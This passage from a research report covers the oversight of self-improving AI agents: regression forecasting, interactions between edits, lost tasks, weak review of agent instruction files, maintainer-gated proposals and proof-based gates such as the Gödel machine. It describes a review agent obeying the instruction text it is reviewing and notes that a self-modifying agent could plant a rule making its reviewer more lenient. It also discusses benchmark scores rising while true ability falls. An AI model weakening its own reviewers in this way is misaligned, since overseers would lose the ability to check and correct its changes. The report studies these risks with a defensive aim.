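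However, the comparison overstates the agent's skill. The random forecaster seems to have picked from all 89 tasks, since an average of five regressions per round is 5.6% of 89. Most of those tasks already passed, so they could not be repaired. If about 30 tasks were failing in at least one attempt, picking at random from those 30 would give a precision of about 19% for repairs. The agent's 33.7% would then be about 1.8 times the random precision, rather than five times. He's measure of directedness avoids this problem because it compares a failure only with the parent's other failures.

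The predictions of damage were much less accurate. The Evolve Agent made 43 of them, and 5 came true. It missed another 40 regressions. Since 43 random guesses would have produced two or three hits, five is weak evidence that the agent could foresee damage. A short at-risk list therefore gives a reviewer almost no assurance, because 40 of the 45 regressions in this experiment were not on one.

Some of the regressions were probably unpredictable. With two attempts per task, a task that the agent solves half the time can pass in one round and fail in the next even without an edit. Some of the predictions of repairs will also have come true by luck.

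The agent may have been better at predicting repairs than regressions because it designs each edit after reading about a failure, so it has studied the tasks it expects to repair. A regression can happen in any of the 60 or so tasks that pass reliably, which the agent has had much less reason to study.

Forecasts may improve if the system learns from its forecasting errors. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) use a separate program to forecast an edit's result on each task before the edit is tested. If the forecast is worse than the current agent's score, the editing agent can revise the edit once. The system also periodically rewrites the forecasting program based on its errors. In 19 of 28 comparisons on programming tasks, the rewritten program predicted the results of edits more accurately than the old one, using edits that neither version had seen.

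Agents evolved with forecasts also improved more on 166 held-out programming tasks, by a median of 13.3 percentage points compared with 5.4 for agents evolved without them. But Xie and colleagues measured the forecaster's accuracy over all outcomes together, so their result does not show that it had become good at spotting regressions in particular.

### Components tested separately

To find out which edits produced AHE's gain, Lin and colleagues put one evolved component at a time into the original harness.

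| Harness | Score on Terminal-Bench 2 | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | |
| With the evolved memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the evolved tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the evolved middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the evolved system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| With all four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Part of the gap comes from the system prompt, which lowered the score when added alone. Including it brings the sum down to 8.8, and the remaining difference of 1.5 points is little more than one task. The components interfere more clearly on the 30 hardest tasks, where the evolved memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the memory, middleware and system prompt all pushing the agent to recheck its work before finishing, which on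 long tasks uses up steps it needs for the work itself.

The evolved system prompt contains 79 lines of general working rules, such as checking work against the real requirements. Lin and colleagues think the agent needs the other components to follow these rules properly. The loss of 2.3 points is only about two tasks and could be partly chance. Even so, someone reading the 79 lines would have found sensible advice and no reason to expect a lower score.

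### Reviewing edits one at a time

Reviewers normally examine a proposed edit by itself and ask whether it is an improvement. This works if the effects of edits simply add up. To measure how far they depart from that, let S₀ be the original score, S_A and S_B the scores with edit A or edit B alone, and S_AB the score with both. The interaction is

I = (S_AB − S₀) − (S_A − S₀) − (S_B − S₀).

If I is zero, the effects add up. If it is negative, the edits get in each other's way.

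*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that tested skill files) estimated the interaction, I, for agents evolved by AHE and by another method, HyperAgents. HyperAgents is a successor to DGM that can also edit its own procedure for making improvements. One of its agents, tested on customer-service tasks at a bank, had a new interface to the bank's tools and new instructions for using them. The original agent succeeded in 27.4% of attempts. The new interface alone raised this to 34.4% and the new instructions alone to 32.0%, but both together raised it only to 32.6%. The interaction was −6.3 points (95% interval −11.7 to −1.2). A reviewer who tested each edit separately would have approved both, leaving the agent slightly worse than with the interface alone. The two AHE agents tested this way showed no clear interaction.

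Edits can also work together when neither helps alone. On Terminal-Bench 2, a HyperAgents version of Codex had new instructions and new code for preparing its working environment. The original scored 69.9%, the instructions alone 69.1%, the code alone 68.0%, and the two together 72.6%. A reviewer who tested each edit separately would have rejected both and could have lost a useful pair, though the differences are small enough that luck may have played a part.

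Wu and colleagues found a larger shortfall when they had a model improve five parts of a harness independently. The edits to each part alone raised the score by 1.9 to 3.0 points, and these gains sum to about 11.6. Combined, the edits raised it by only 4.9 points, even after an extra round of editing to resolve conflicts between them. Editing all five parts jointly from the start left the score about three points below the original. Editing one part at a time therefore worked well, but the separate results overstated the combined benefit by more than a factor of two.

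Harm can also build up over several edits. The system in *HarnessX* (2026) rejects any edit that loses even one previously solved task. In one experiment, it accepted five edits of the same type in a row, but the sixth brought a 14% drop. The earlier edits had been creating conflicts with one another that were too small for a check on any single edit to detect.

Code edits carry an additional risk because one mistake can affect every task. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an AHE run in which a faulty middleware edit broke the rules for message order, and many tasks failed at once. The researchers found this by rerunning saved versions of the agent on the same 80 earlier tasks. The final version performed better overall than the original, but one task still failed after the mistake had been corrected.

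Reviewers therefore need to test an edit inside the harness it will join, and compare the result with an older version as well as the latest one. They should also check periodically whether old edits still help, by removing them one at a time. For ten edits, this takes ten tests, while testing every combination would take an impractical 1,024.

### Sixteen agents tested again

The same November 2026 study gives the best evidence on what evolved agents lose. Wang and colleagues tested AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA. A-Evolve and GEPA mostly distil an agent's experience into reusable guidance, although they can also change code. The researchers applied each method to two coding agents, MiniSWE and Codex, on two benchmarks, the 97 banking tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. This produced sixteen evolved agents, all running on GPT-5.4. The methods could edit MiniSWE's source code,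 but for Codex they could edit only the prompts, skills, settings and surrounding code. The researchers used a reimplementation of AHE that kept the manifest but accepted every edit whose test finished, whatever the score.

Each agent attempted every task eight times. Reliability is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and coverage is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once. A lost task is one that the original agent solved at least once and the evolved agent never solved.

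Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen agents and coverage in ten. AHE improved reliability in all four of its settings, by 2.1 to 5.9 points. But all sixteen agents gained some tasks and lost others.

| Evolved agent | Reliability before | Reliability after | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, MiniSWE, banking | 27.4% | 32.9% | 15 | 4 |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE, banking | 27.4% | 32.6% | 13 | 10 |
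| AHE, Codex, banking | 30.3% | 36.2% | 12 | 6 |
| HyperAgents, Codex, banking | 30.3% | 36.9% | 11 | 2 |
| AHE, MiniSWE, Terminal-Bench 2 | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4 | 3 |
| AHE, Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.9% | 72.1% | 5 | 4 |

Some of this turnover is due to chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each made eight attempts, about a quarter of the time the first would solve the task and the second would not, and the task would count as lost. The number of lost tasks therefore overstates how much ability the agents lost.

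The logs show that at least some of the losses were real changes in behaviour. In one banking task, a customer wanted to open a checking account and a savings account and to transfer funds. The original Codex agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, and the version evolved by AHE succeeded in none. In the attempt that Wang and colleagues examined, the evolved version opened the checking account and stopped.

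Results on the image-rendering task improved in one case and worsened in another. A-Evolve raised MiniSWE's successes from two to six out of eight, and in the successful attempt the researchers examined, the agent submitted a self-contained program. GEPA lowered Codex's successes from six to one. In a failed attempt, the evolved agent submitted a program that depended on another file in its workspace. The program produced the right image there but failed in the test environment, where that file was missing.

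### What a single score leaves out

The first two rows of the table show why a single score cannot verify a change. Both agents began at 27.4% and ended within half a point of each other, but one lost four tasks and the other lost ten. An owner who saw only the 5.2-point rise in reliability would not know that the agent had lost ten tasks, or whether the bank's customers depend on any of them. The score counts every task equally, so gains on several minor requests can offset the loss of the ability to file a dispute.

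The score also omits cost and performance on other benchmarks. Eight of the eleven agents with better reliability cost more per attempt than the originals. Wang and colleagues also took the agents evolved on Terminal-Bench 2 and ran them, without further editing, on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. MiniSWE as evolved by AHE had gained 4.4 points of reliability on Terminal-Bench 2, but it was 2.3 points less reliable than the original on DeepSWE. It solved slightly more of the DeepSWE tasks at least once, so whether it improved there depends on the measure.

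Checking an edit for damage therefore requires results for each task, from several attempts, before and after the edit. With a manifest, the reviewer can also compare those results with the edit's predicted effects. The reviewer must still decide how much damage to accept, and a strict limit can reject the best agent. Wang and colleagues replayed sixteen sets of four saved agents under a rule that accepted a new version only if its average score rose and its losses stayed small. This rule kept the best agent in six sets. The methods' original rules, most of which accepted any version that completed its tests, kept the best agent in fifteen sets but also kept many worse ones.

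Wang and colleagues then used their findings to make four changes to A-Evolve, which eight experts also reviewed. When scores are tied, the revised method selects versions with fewer regressions. It also instructs the editing model to preserve working behaviour. It achieved the highest reliability of the five methods in all four settings, but its agents still lost between one and five tasks each.

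## Who reviews changes to agent instruction files, and what reviewers catch

A benchmark can show what an edit to an agent's harness repaired or broke. A project with an AGENTS.md file and a few skills is unlikely to have a benchmark for them, so it depends on somebody reading each change. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 changes to such files in popular open-source projects. About 72% of the changes received no substantive review, meaning no reviewer, human or AI, evaluated the instruction file's content. The paper also reports that three AI reviewers raised almost none of the concerns people had raised. The first finding is solid, but the second supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

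### Why no compiler can check a rule

A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of its language, and a test compares the program's output with a known right answer. A plain-language rule has no such source of right answers, which software testers call an oracle. "Always run the tests before replying" is grammatical even if it is bad advice, and no program can tell whether the project needs it, whether it is still current, or whether it is safe.

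Some parts of an instruction file are easier to check. In one of the paper's examples, a rule told agents to build with a version of Go, a programming language, that did not exist yet. A short script could have caught that. Researchers can also measure what a rule makes an agent do, as the tests of revised skill files did, but such a test can't show whether the project wants the rule. A maintainer of Quarkus, a Java framework, read a rule about an option called onlyIf and asked whether the project wanted AI agents to use the option at all. Only somebody who knows the project can answer that. Yang and colleagues call review the "only quality gate" for these files, which is a little too strong in general but right for such questions.

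### The sample and the coding

In an April 2026 snapshot of World of Code, an archive of open-source version histories, the researchers found about 460,000 commits that touched files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .cursorrules or SKILL.md. They traced these commits to pull requests on GitHub. They kept only pull requests that came from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and whose files and comments they could fully recover. This left 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 repositories.

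To be included, each pull request also needed a comment from someone other than its author, though an automated status message counted. The sample leaves out changes that drew no comments and small projects, which probably review less. Both omissions suggest that the true share of unreviewed changes is higher than the study's figure.

The researchers then decided which of 23,651 comments concerned the instruction file. They used two rules to classify 92% of them. A comment counted if the reviewer had attached it to a line of the file, or if it was a bare approval of a pull request that changed only instruction files. The researchers judged the rest by hand, with moderate agreement (0.63, where 1 is perfect).

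Two of them then read the relevant comments, without knowing who or what had written each one, and noted any concerns raised. They counted a request to list missing prerequisites as a concern, but not a summary of the change or a comment like "Looks good to me." The two agreed very closely (0.92) on whether a comment raised any concern.

### From 2,870 changes to 792 substantive reviews

| Who commented on the pull request | Changes | Comment on the instruction file | Substantive review of it |
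|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 717 | 0 | 0 |
| People only | 882 | 411 | 242 |
| AI reviewers only | 484 | 337 | 194 |
| People and AI reviewers | 530 | 446 | 353 |
| Other automated tools only | 257 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 2,870 | 1,200 | 792 |

Reviewers commented on the instruction file in 42% of the changes and made a substantive point about it in 28%. In another 949 changes, a third of the total, they commented only on other parts of the pull request. A study that only checked whether a pull request had a review would have counted these changes as reviewed.

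The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It gives the share without substantive review as 71.9%, but 792 out of 2,870 had substantive review, which leaves 72.4%. The text gives 721 changes with no effective review, while the table gives 717. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion.

More importantly, the 792 include changes on which only an AI reviewer made a substantive point. The paper doesn't report how many received one from a person, but its other figures allow a good estimate. People wrote 2,687 of the relevant comments, and 73.9% of these were substantive. That is almost exactly the number of comments (1,987) from which the researchers built their benchmark of human concerns, which covered 468 pull requests after they removed a few mistaken comments. So people probably gave substantive review to only about 16% of the changes.

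Many comments on the instruction file raised no concern. When people wrote such comments, they were usually bare approvals, which made up 18.9% of all human comments. AI reviewers instead tended to write walkthroughs, which summarize each file without assessing the change. Walkthroughs made up 39.5% of AI reviewers' comments.

### AI authorship, bundling and additions

The changes are hard to review partly because AI wrote or helped to write many of them. At least 963, or 34%, carried explicit signs of this, and the true share is probably higher because people do not always disclose their use of AI. The person who submits such a change may not know why a rule is there, and so may be unable to explain it to the reviewer. The rule may also describe something that never existed. A maintainer of PrivateBin, a tool for sharing encrypted text, found that a proposed instruction file referred to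 a "public" directory the repository did not have, and guessed that the reference came from the project's advice on secure installation.

About 69% of the changes were part of a larger pull request, typically with four other files, and most often with code. A reviewer with limited time has good reason to check the code first, since a mistake there can break the product that day. In 949 pull requests, reviewers commented, but not on the instruction file. That fits this explanation, although the study did not test whether the same edits would have received more attention if submitted alone.

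In 67% of the pull requests, the author added instructions and deleted none. This category includes both new files and lines added to existing files, although the paper's summary describes them all as brand-new files. Comparing MJ Rathbun's personality file with OpenClaw's default would have immediately exposed the missing section on limits. A new AGENTS.md has no earlier version to compare it with, so a reviewer has to notice what is missing without one. Lines added to an existing file may conflict with a rule further up that the diff does not show.

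### What people and AI reviewers raise

The researchers sorted the concerns into 16 types. The table gives the share of each group's comments that raised some of them.

| Concern | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A statement about the project is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content has no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should perhaps not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
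| The content is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Security | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| A command, path or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

AI reviewers mostly raised problems that anyone could confirm from the repository. One noticed, for example, that an instruction file gave a different Node.js version from the project's settings. Human reviewers more often asked whether a rule was true, complete or worth having. On Jitsi Meet, a video-calling program, a reviewer said one passage just listed dependencies and did nothing useful. Security concerns were about equally common in both groups. One person pointed out that permission to run any "cat" command, which prints a file's contents, would let the agent read a file of passwords and send it to the model.

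These shares describe what each group wrote and do not measure ability, since a person who sees that an AI reviewer has already flagged a typing error has no reason to flag it again. The researchers also looked at 139 AI-written changes that both a person and an AI had reviewed. In 109 of them (78%), the AI had missed at least one concern that the person raised. They do not report how often the person missed something the AI had raised. The paper's introduction also describes the 78% as the share of AI-written changes that draw in a human, but all 139 already had a human reviewer.

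### Three AI reviewers on the same changes

To test ability more directly, the researchers checked the human concerns against the repository, the web and the author's response, and kept 1,962. They then restored each project to its state at the time of review and ran three products' ordinary review commands on the full repository. The products were scored on 1,912 concerns from 446 pull requests. The researchers could not rebuild the other 22 pull requests, though the paper gives that number as 12. Two people judged whether each AI review had raised the same concern in the same direction, and had to quote the words that raised it.

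| Product | Model | Human concerns it also raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |

Together the three products raised 132 of the concerns, or 6.9%, and only three concerns appeared in the reviews of all three. They raised none of the 38 concerns about invented content. In one case, a person pointed out that an instruction file for Microsoft's Azure referred to a folder that did not exist, but OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure. Codex's low score may partly reflect low effort, since nearly a third of its reviews were shorter than 600 characters.

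An agent reviewing a change to an instruction file may load the proposed text and follow it as its own instructions. Yang and colleagues report several cases of this problem, which is specific to instruction files. It would be a serious weakness in a self-modifying system, because an agent could add a rule that makes its own reviewer more lenient. A simple precaution would be to load the old version of the file during the review.

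### How much the low scores prove

The benchmark measures agreement with concerns that people had already raised, so an AI reviewer would get no credit for finding a real mistake that nobody had mentioned. Two human reviewers of the same file might not agree much either, but the study doesn't compare human reviewers with each other. The paper acknowledges this in its discussion of limits, where it says only that the products fail to recover human judgement.

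In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short programs that a benchmark labelled as correct or faulty. When the models also had to explain and fix each fault, they rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct. Many of those programs turned out to be faulty, and the rate fell to 5.9% once the labels were corrected. One round of checking found 39 new defects, 29 of which a model had already named. Under the original labels, those 29 reports had counted as mistakes by the model.

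Models that review old pull requests can judge them by facts that came later. This probably happened when Codex and Claude Code both called Java 25 the latest long-term-support version and told the pull request's author to update a file that named Java 21. Java 25 is a real long-term-support release from September 2025, although the paper says the models invented this fact.

The concerns that all three products missed were not trivial, because authors went on to act on 71% of them, compared with 55% of those that at least one product caught. The paper also cites comparable tests on ordinary code, in which single AI tools recovered 20% to 32% of the known concerns and four tools together recovered 41.5%. The measure alone therefore probably doesn't explain scores below 4%. The products' ordinary review commands may explain part of the low scores, if they are designed mainly for code. Nobody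 in the study tried a prompt asking whether each rule is true, needed and current.

All three models now have successors, and the most closely related later results are again about code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude's 5.5 models on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and it rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. The 45% may overstate its error rate, because for 32 of the wrong patches the original bug report arguably did not require what the stricter test checked.

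The evidence suggests that a project that replaced its human reviewers with AI review products like these would probably not hear the same concerns about its instruction files. It does not show that the AI reviews are worthless, or that a newer model with suitable instructions would do as badly.

### The case for AI review

Models review best when programs are short and have a clear written requirement. Farrag found that the six models, mostly small and fast ones, accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. When a model rightly rejected a program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, and 85.1% of the time on the two strictest sets of tests. But most of those programs had planted faults. A change to an instruction file also seldom comes with a statement of what the file should contain, so its reviewer has much less to compare it with.

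Opus is an imperfect reviewer, but it is worth its cost as an extra check. If one patch in six is wrong, about the rate Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, then 83% of patches are correct without review. Among those that Opus accepts at high effort, 91% are correct, and each review costs about 12 cents. If Opus were the only check, it would still accept about one wrong patch for every ten correct ones.

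The census of instruction files also contains evidence in favour of AI review. When only AI reviewers commented on a pull request, 40% of the changes received a substantive point about the instruction file, compared with 27% when only people commented. The share was 67% when both took part, although projects that use both may simply be more careful. People raised the more valuable concerns but often did not look at the file.

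In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), some practitioners objected to having AI both write and review code because they worried that the AI reviewer could miss the AI writer's errors. This arrangement was still uncommon in the census, where 148 of 2,675 changes with suitable records (5.5%) were written by an AI and had only AI reviewers.

### Volume, size and trust

Reviewers also have more to read than they used to. OpenAI's Codex alone opened over 400,000 pull requests within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

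For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. For each of several problems, a few hundred respondents said whether they encountered it more or less often than before AI-assisted coding.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
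| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than he or she wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is an improvement, perhaps because AI writes fuller descriptions. The figures rely on memory and come from one company that encourages AI use. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that studies of public repositories disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger than human ones. The studies do find that larger ones meet more resistance and are less likely to be merged.

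In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests by AI agents. Some 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. But when they compared pull requests within the same repositories, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Much of the apparent neglect of AI-written code therefore seems to come from which repositories agents work in. The content of the reviews differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

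Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about reviewing human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they began with less trust in the AI-written ones. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. These answers are self-reports, and reviewers may be less strict in practice when they are busy.

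An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, suggests that code complexity may affect reviews more than trust in AI does. The experiment showed 385 developers proposed code revisions and varied whether the label said a human or an AI had written them. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer who distrusts AI can still approve a bad change because it is too long to follow. One developer told Newman and colleagues that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

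Using AI to review does not seem to have made it easier to keep up. In the same survey, 78% of respondents said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI review because they are already overwhelmed. It also gives them more machine-written text to judge. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), a user study, found that adding explanations to AI reviews significantly changed how much developers trusted and agreed with them. That could do harm when an explanation is fluent but wrong, as some of the diagnoses in Rong He's experiments were.

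None of these surveys and experiments examined instruction files separately. But an edit to an instruction file usually arrives in the kind of pull request they describe, so reviewers have to divide their attention between it and the code. A project could partly avoid this by requiring separate pull requests for such edits. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues favoured a similar approach, in which tools and the people submitting a change do more of the checking before a reviewer sees it.

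### Eight experts who had to choose first

Review can also take place under much better conditions. Wang and colleagues asked eight experts to review four revisions to A-Evolve proposed by EvoAudit, a partly automated procedure. For each revision, an expert first saw the original rule and the evidence about its faults, then chose a direction for the revision, and only afterward saw EvoAudit's proposal. This order matters because a person who reads a confident proposal first may find it hard to think of alternatives.

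The experts then judged whether the evidence supported the change, whether it dealt with the problem, and what should happen next.

The paper reports averages per proposal. Multiplied out over eight experts and four proposals, they give these totals.

| Judgement | Out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The expert's first choice matched EvoAudit's direction | 24 |
| The evidence gave enough support | 25 |
| The proposal largely addressed the problem | 26 |
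| "Test this approach as written" | 27 |

The 24 matches are the most informative result, because the experts made those choices before the proposals could influence them. The 27 approvals are harder to interpret, because at least three came from an expert who had first chosen a different direction or said there was too little evidence to choose. They may have found good reasons in the proposal, or they may have accepted it because it sounded plausible. The experts reviewed only these four proposals, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rejected a bad one.

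Approval also meant only that a proposal deserved a test. The other options were to revise it first, drop it, or say that there was not enough information. Experts could reasonably approve a change they expected to fail if the test took few resources and the result would be useful. According to the paper's ethics statement, neither expert endorsement nor better benchmark scores establish that a system is safe to deploy. The revised method's higher scores also don't show which approvals were right, because the researchers tested all four revisions together.

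### A system in which agents propose and maintainers merge

Huawei has built a working system that separates proposing changes from approving them in this way. *CANNBOT-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write kernels, the low-level programs that run single operations on an AI chip. A separate "self-evolving agent" reads the logs of every run and looks for repeated failures, useful fixes and rules that have stopped working.

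The agent can write a new observation, such as a compiler error and its fix, directly into a shared wiki called CAKE Book, where it marks the page as awaiting human review. If a lesson calls for a change to the system's own skills, prompts or code, the agent opens an issue or a pull request with the evidence attached, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. A wiki entry becomes a candidate for the permanent instructions once it has repeatedly proved useful, has evidence from actual runs, and clearly states which hardware and software versions it applies to.

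The records address some of the weaknesses the census found. Each entry lists the runs it came from, the chip, the software versions, the results and any reviewers' notes, so a maintainer can look up why a rule exists and where it applies. If later runs contradict a rule, the agent records the conflict and opens a new request. The older entry stays, with its scope marked. Reviewers of ordinary instruction files had to spot outdated rules from memory.

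The wiki is less protected than the repository. Review status is one of several factors in how search ranks wiki pages for agents, which suggests that agents can read and act on pages nobody has approved. Pan and colleagues accept this trade-off, describing the wiki as the system's fast memory and the reviewed files as its stable memory. But a wrong lesson on the wiki could influence many runs before a maintainer sees it.

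The paper does not report how many pull requests the agent opens, how many the maintainers reject, or how often they merge a bad one. The agent works around the clock, so it could easily open more pull requests than the maintainers can read carefully. Huawei could estimate how often the maintainers merge bad ones by occasionally including a pull request with a known fault and counting how often they catch it.

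## Proof in place of review: the Gödel machine and a verified zip library

Huawei's maintainers have to read every change that its agents propose, so their time limits how many changes the system can safely adopt. A proof could replace much of that reading. If a program proves that a change is an improvement, a small checking program can confirm the proof, however long it is. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that applies this idea to all of its own software. In 2026 an AI wrote a real compression library with machine-checked proofs. A tester who tried to break it found no faults in the proved code, but found two in code that the proofs did not cover.

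### How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs about the machine. It works from axioms, which are statements the machine accepts without proof. They describe the hardware, the starting code and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include a utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

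The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a replacement program and a proof. It is looking for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

Here u is expected utility, and t is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its present code and searching for other replacements. When the proof searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the replacement program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher itself.

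Because of the right-hand side, a rewrite that adds utility can still fail this rule. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 units of utility, but adopting it would rule out a better one, worth 9, that the searcher would otherwise find within the hour. Waiting is then worth more than switching, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem for the first rewrite unless its axioms are wrong. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the starting searcher. He also argues that later rewrites need no separate guarantee, because the expected utility of switching already includes everything the new program will do later.

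The proof search can be very slow. Schmidhuber's searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and gives each a share of time that depends on its length. If the program that succeeds has 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 16, it gets 1/16²⁰ of the time, so the search can take about 10²⁴ times as long as running that program alone. This factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine might reduce it by improving its own searcher, but it has to find the first improvement at the original speed. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the search by replacing proof with benchmark tests.

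### What a person still has to read

People don't need to read the Gödel machine's proofs, but they do need to read the parts of the machine that every proof depends on. A proof-writing program can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which insert an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record something read from the machine's memory. As long as those instructions work, no proof can contain an invalid step.

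| Part to read | What a mistake in it would do |
|---|---|
| Axioms about the hardware and starting code | The machine proves facts about a computer that differs from the real one |
| Axioms about the environment | A rewrite that is provably good on paper does harm in the real world |
| Utility function | The machine gets provably better at the wrong thing |
| Proof checker | The machine adopts a rewrite without a valid proof |

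The utility function is probably the hardest of these to get right. Suppose a firm's coding agent were a Gödel machine whose utility function counted only passing tests. It might prove that it should stop explaining its work to colleagues, because explanations take time. The proof would be valid, but the firm would lose useful explanations because nobody had thought to include them in the utility function.

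The machine can also change its axioms and even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new version is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber points out that this requirement prevents a switch to a bogus function that promises huge rewards. But after several rewrites, a reviewer may find a utility function that the designers never saw, and would need the whole chain of proofs to check that it was justified.

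That chain would be a better explanation of the changes than the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs were. The diagnoses in those logs may have had little effect on the edits, whereas a Gödel machine cannot rewrite itself until it has the proof. But the proof establishes only that expected utility will rise, so a person could confirm every step and still be unable to predict what the new program will do.

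### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of reasoning to a gate, a program that must accept or reject every proposed change to an agent. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change.

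1. Call a program good if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and bad if it outputs anything else or never stops. The current agent is bad, so any good program would be an improvement.
2. Write a candidate program that can run the gate on its own code. A standard theorem guarantees that such a program exists.
3. Have the candidate output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.
4. If the gate accepts the candidate, it has accepted a bad program. If it rejects the candidate, it has rejected a good one.

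Adding randomness does not help, because Moser and colleagues show that no randomized gate can be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate.

But none of this rules out a proof about a particular program. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove good never accepts a bad one if its axioms are true, but it also rejects some good ones. The Gödel machine makes this trade-off by ignoring any rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

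A gate can also regain its guarantee by using a limited test. If it runs each candidate from a finite list for a fixed time, it will find an improvement, as measured by that test, whenever the list contains one. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which the limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. Benchmarks are limited tests too, so a system's true score could be falling even if its benchmark score rises every round.

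### Löb's theorem

The candidate in that argument also shows why a system has trouble trusting its own proofs. Suppose the gate accepts only candidates it can prove are good. Anyone who trusts the gate can see that it will reject this candidate, because accepting it would be a mistake. The candidate will then output 1, so it is good. The gate can't use this reasoning, because if it could prove that it never makes mistakes, it could prove that the candidate is good and would accept it, which would make the candidate bad.

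Martin Löb proved the general result in 1955. Write □S for "the system can prove S". Löb's theorem is that if a system can prove

□S → S,

then it can already prove S. The formula means "if I can prove S, then S is true", which looks like the least that any system should believe about itself. But a consistent system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. If it could prove the formula for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1.

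Suppose a machine could switch to a successor that uses the same axioms and acts whenever it proves an action safe. Before switching, the machine must prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This is □S → S again, with "the action is safe" as S. The machine can prove this for actions it can already prove safe, but not for every action the successor might consider. It needs the general guarantee because the successor is meant to handle situations the machine has not worked through.

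This seems to weaken one of Schmidhuber's examples. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But much of the value of a faster search comes from later rewrites, which are good only if what the searcher proves is true. The machine could more easily justify the change on other grounds, such as leaving more time for ordinary work.

### Ways round Löb's theorem

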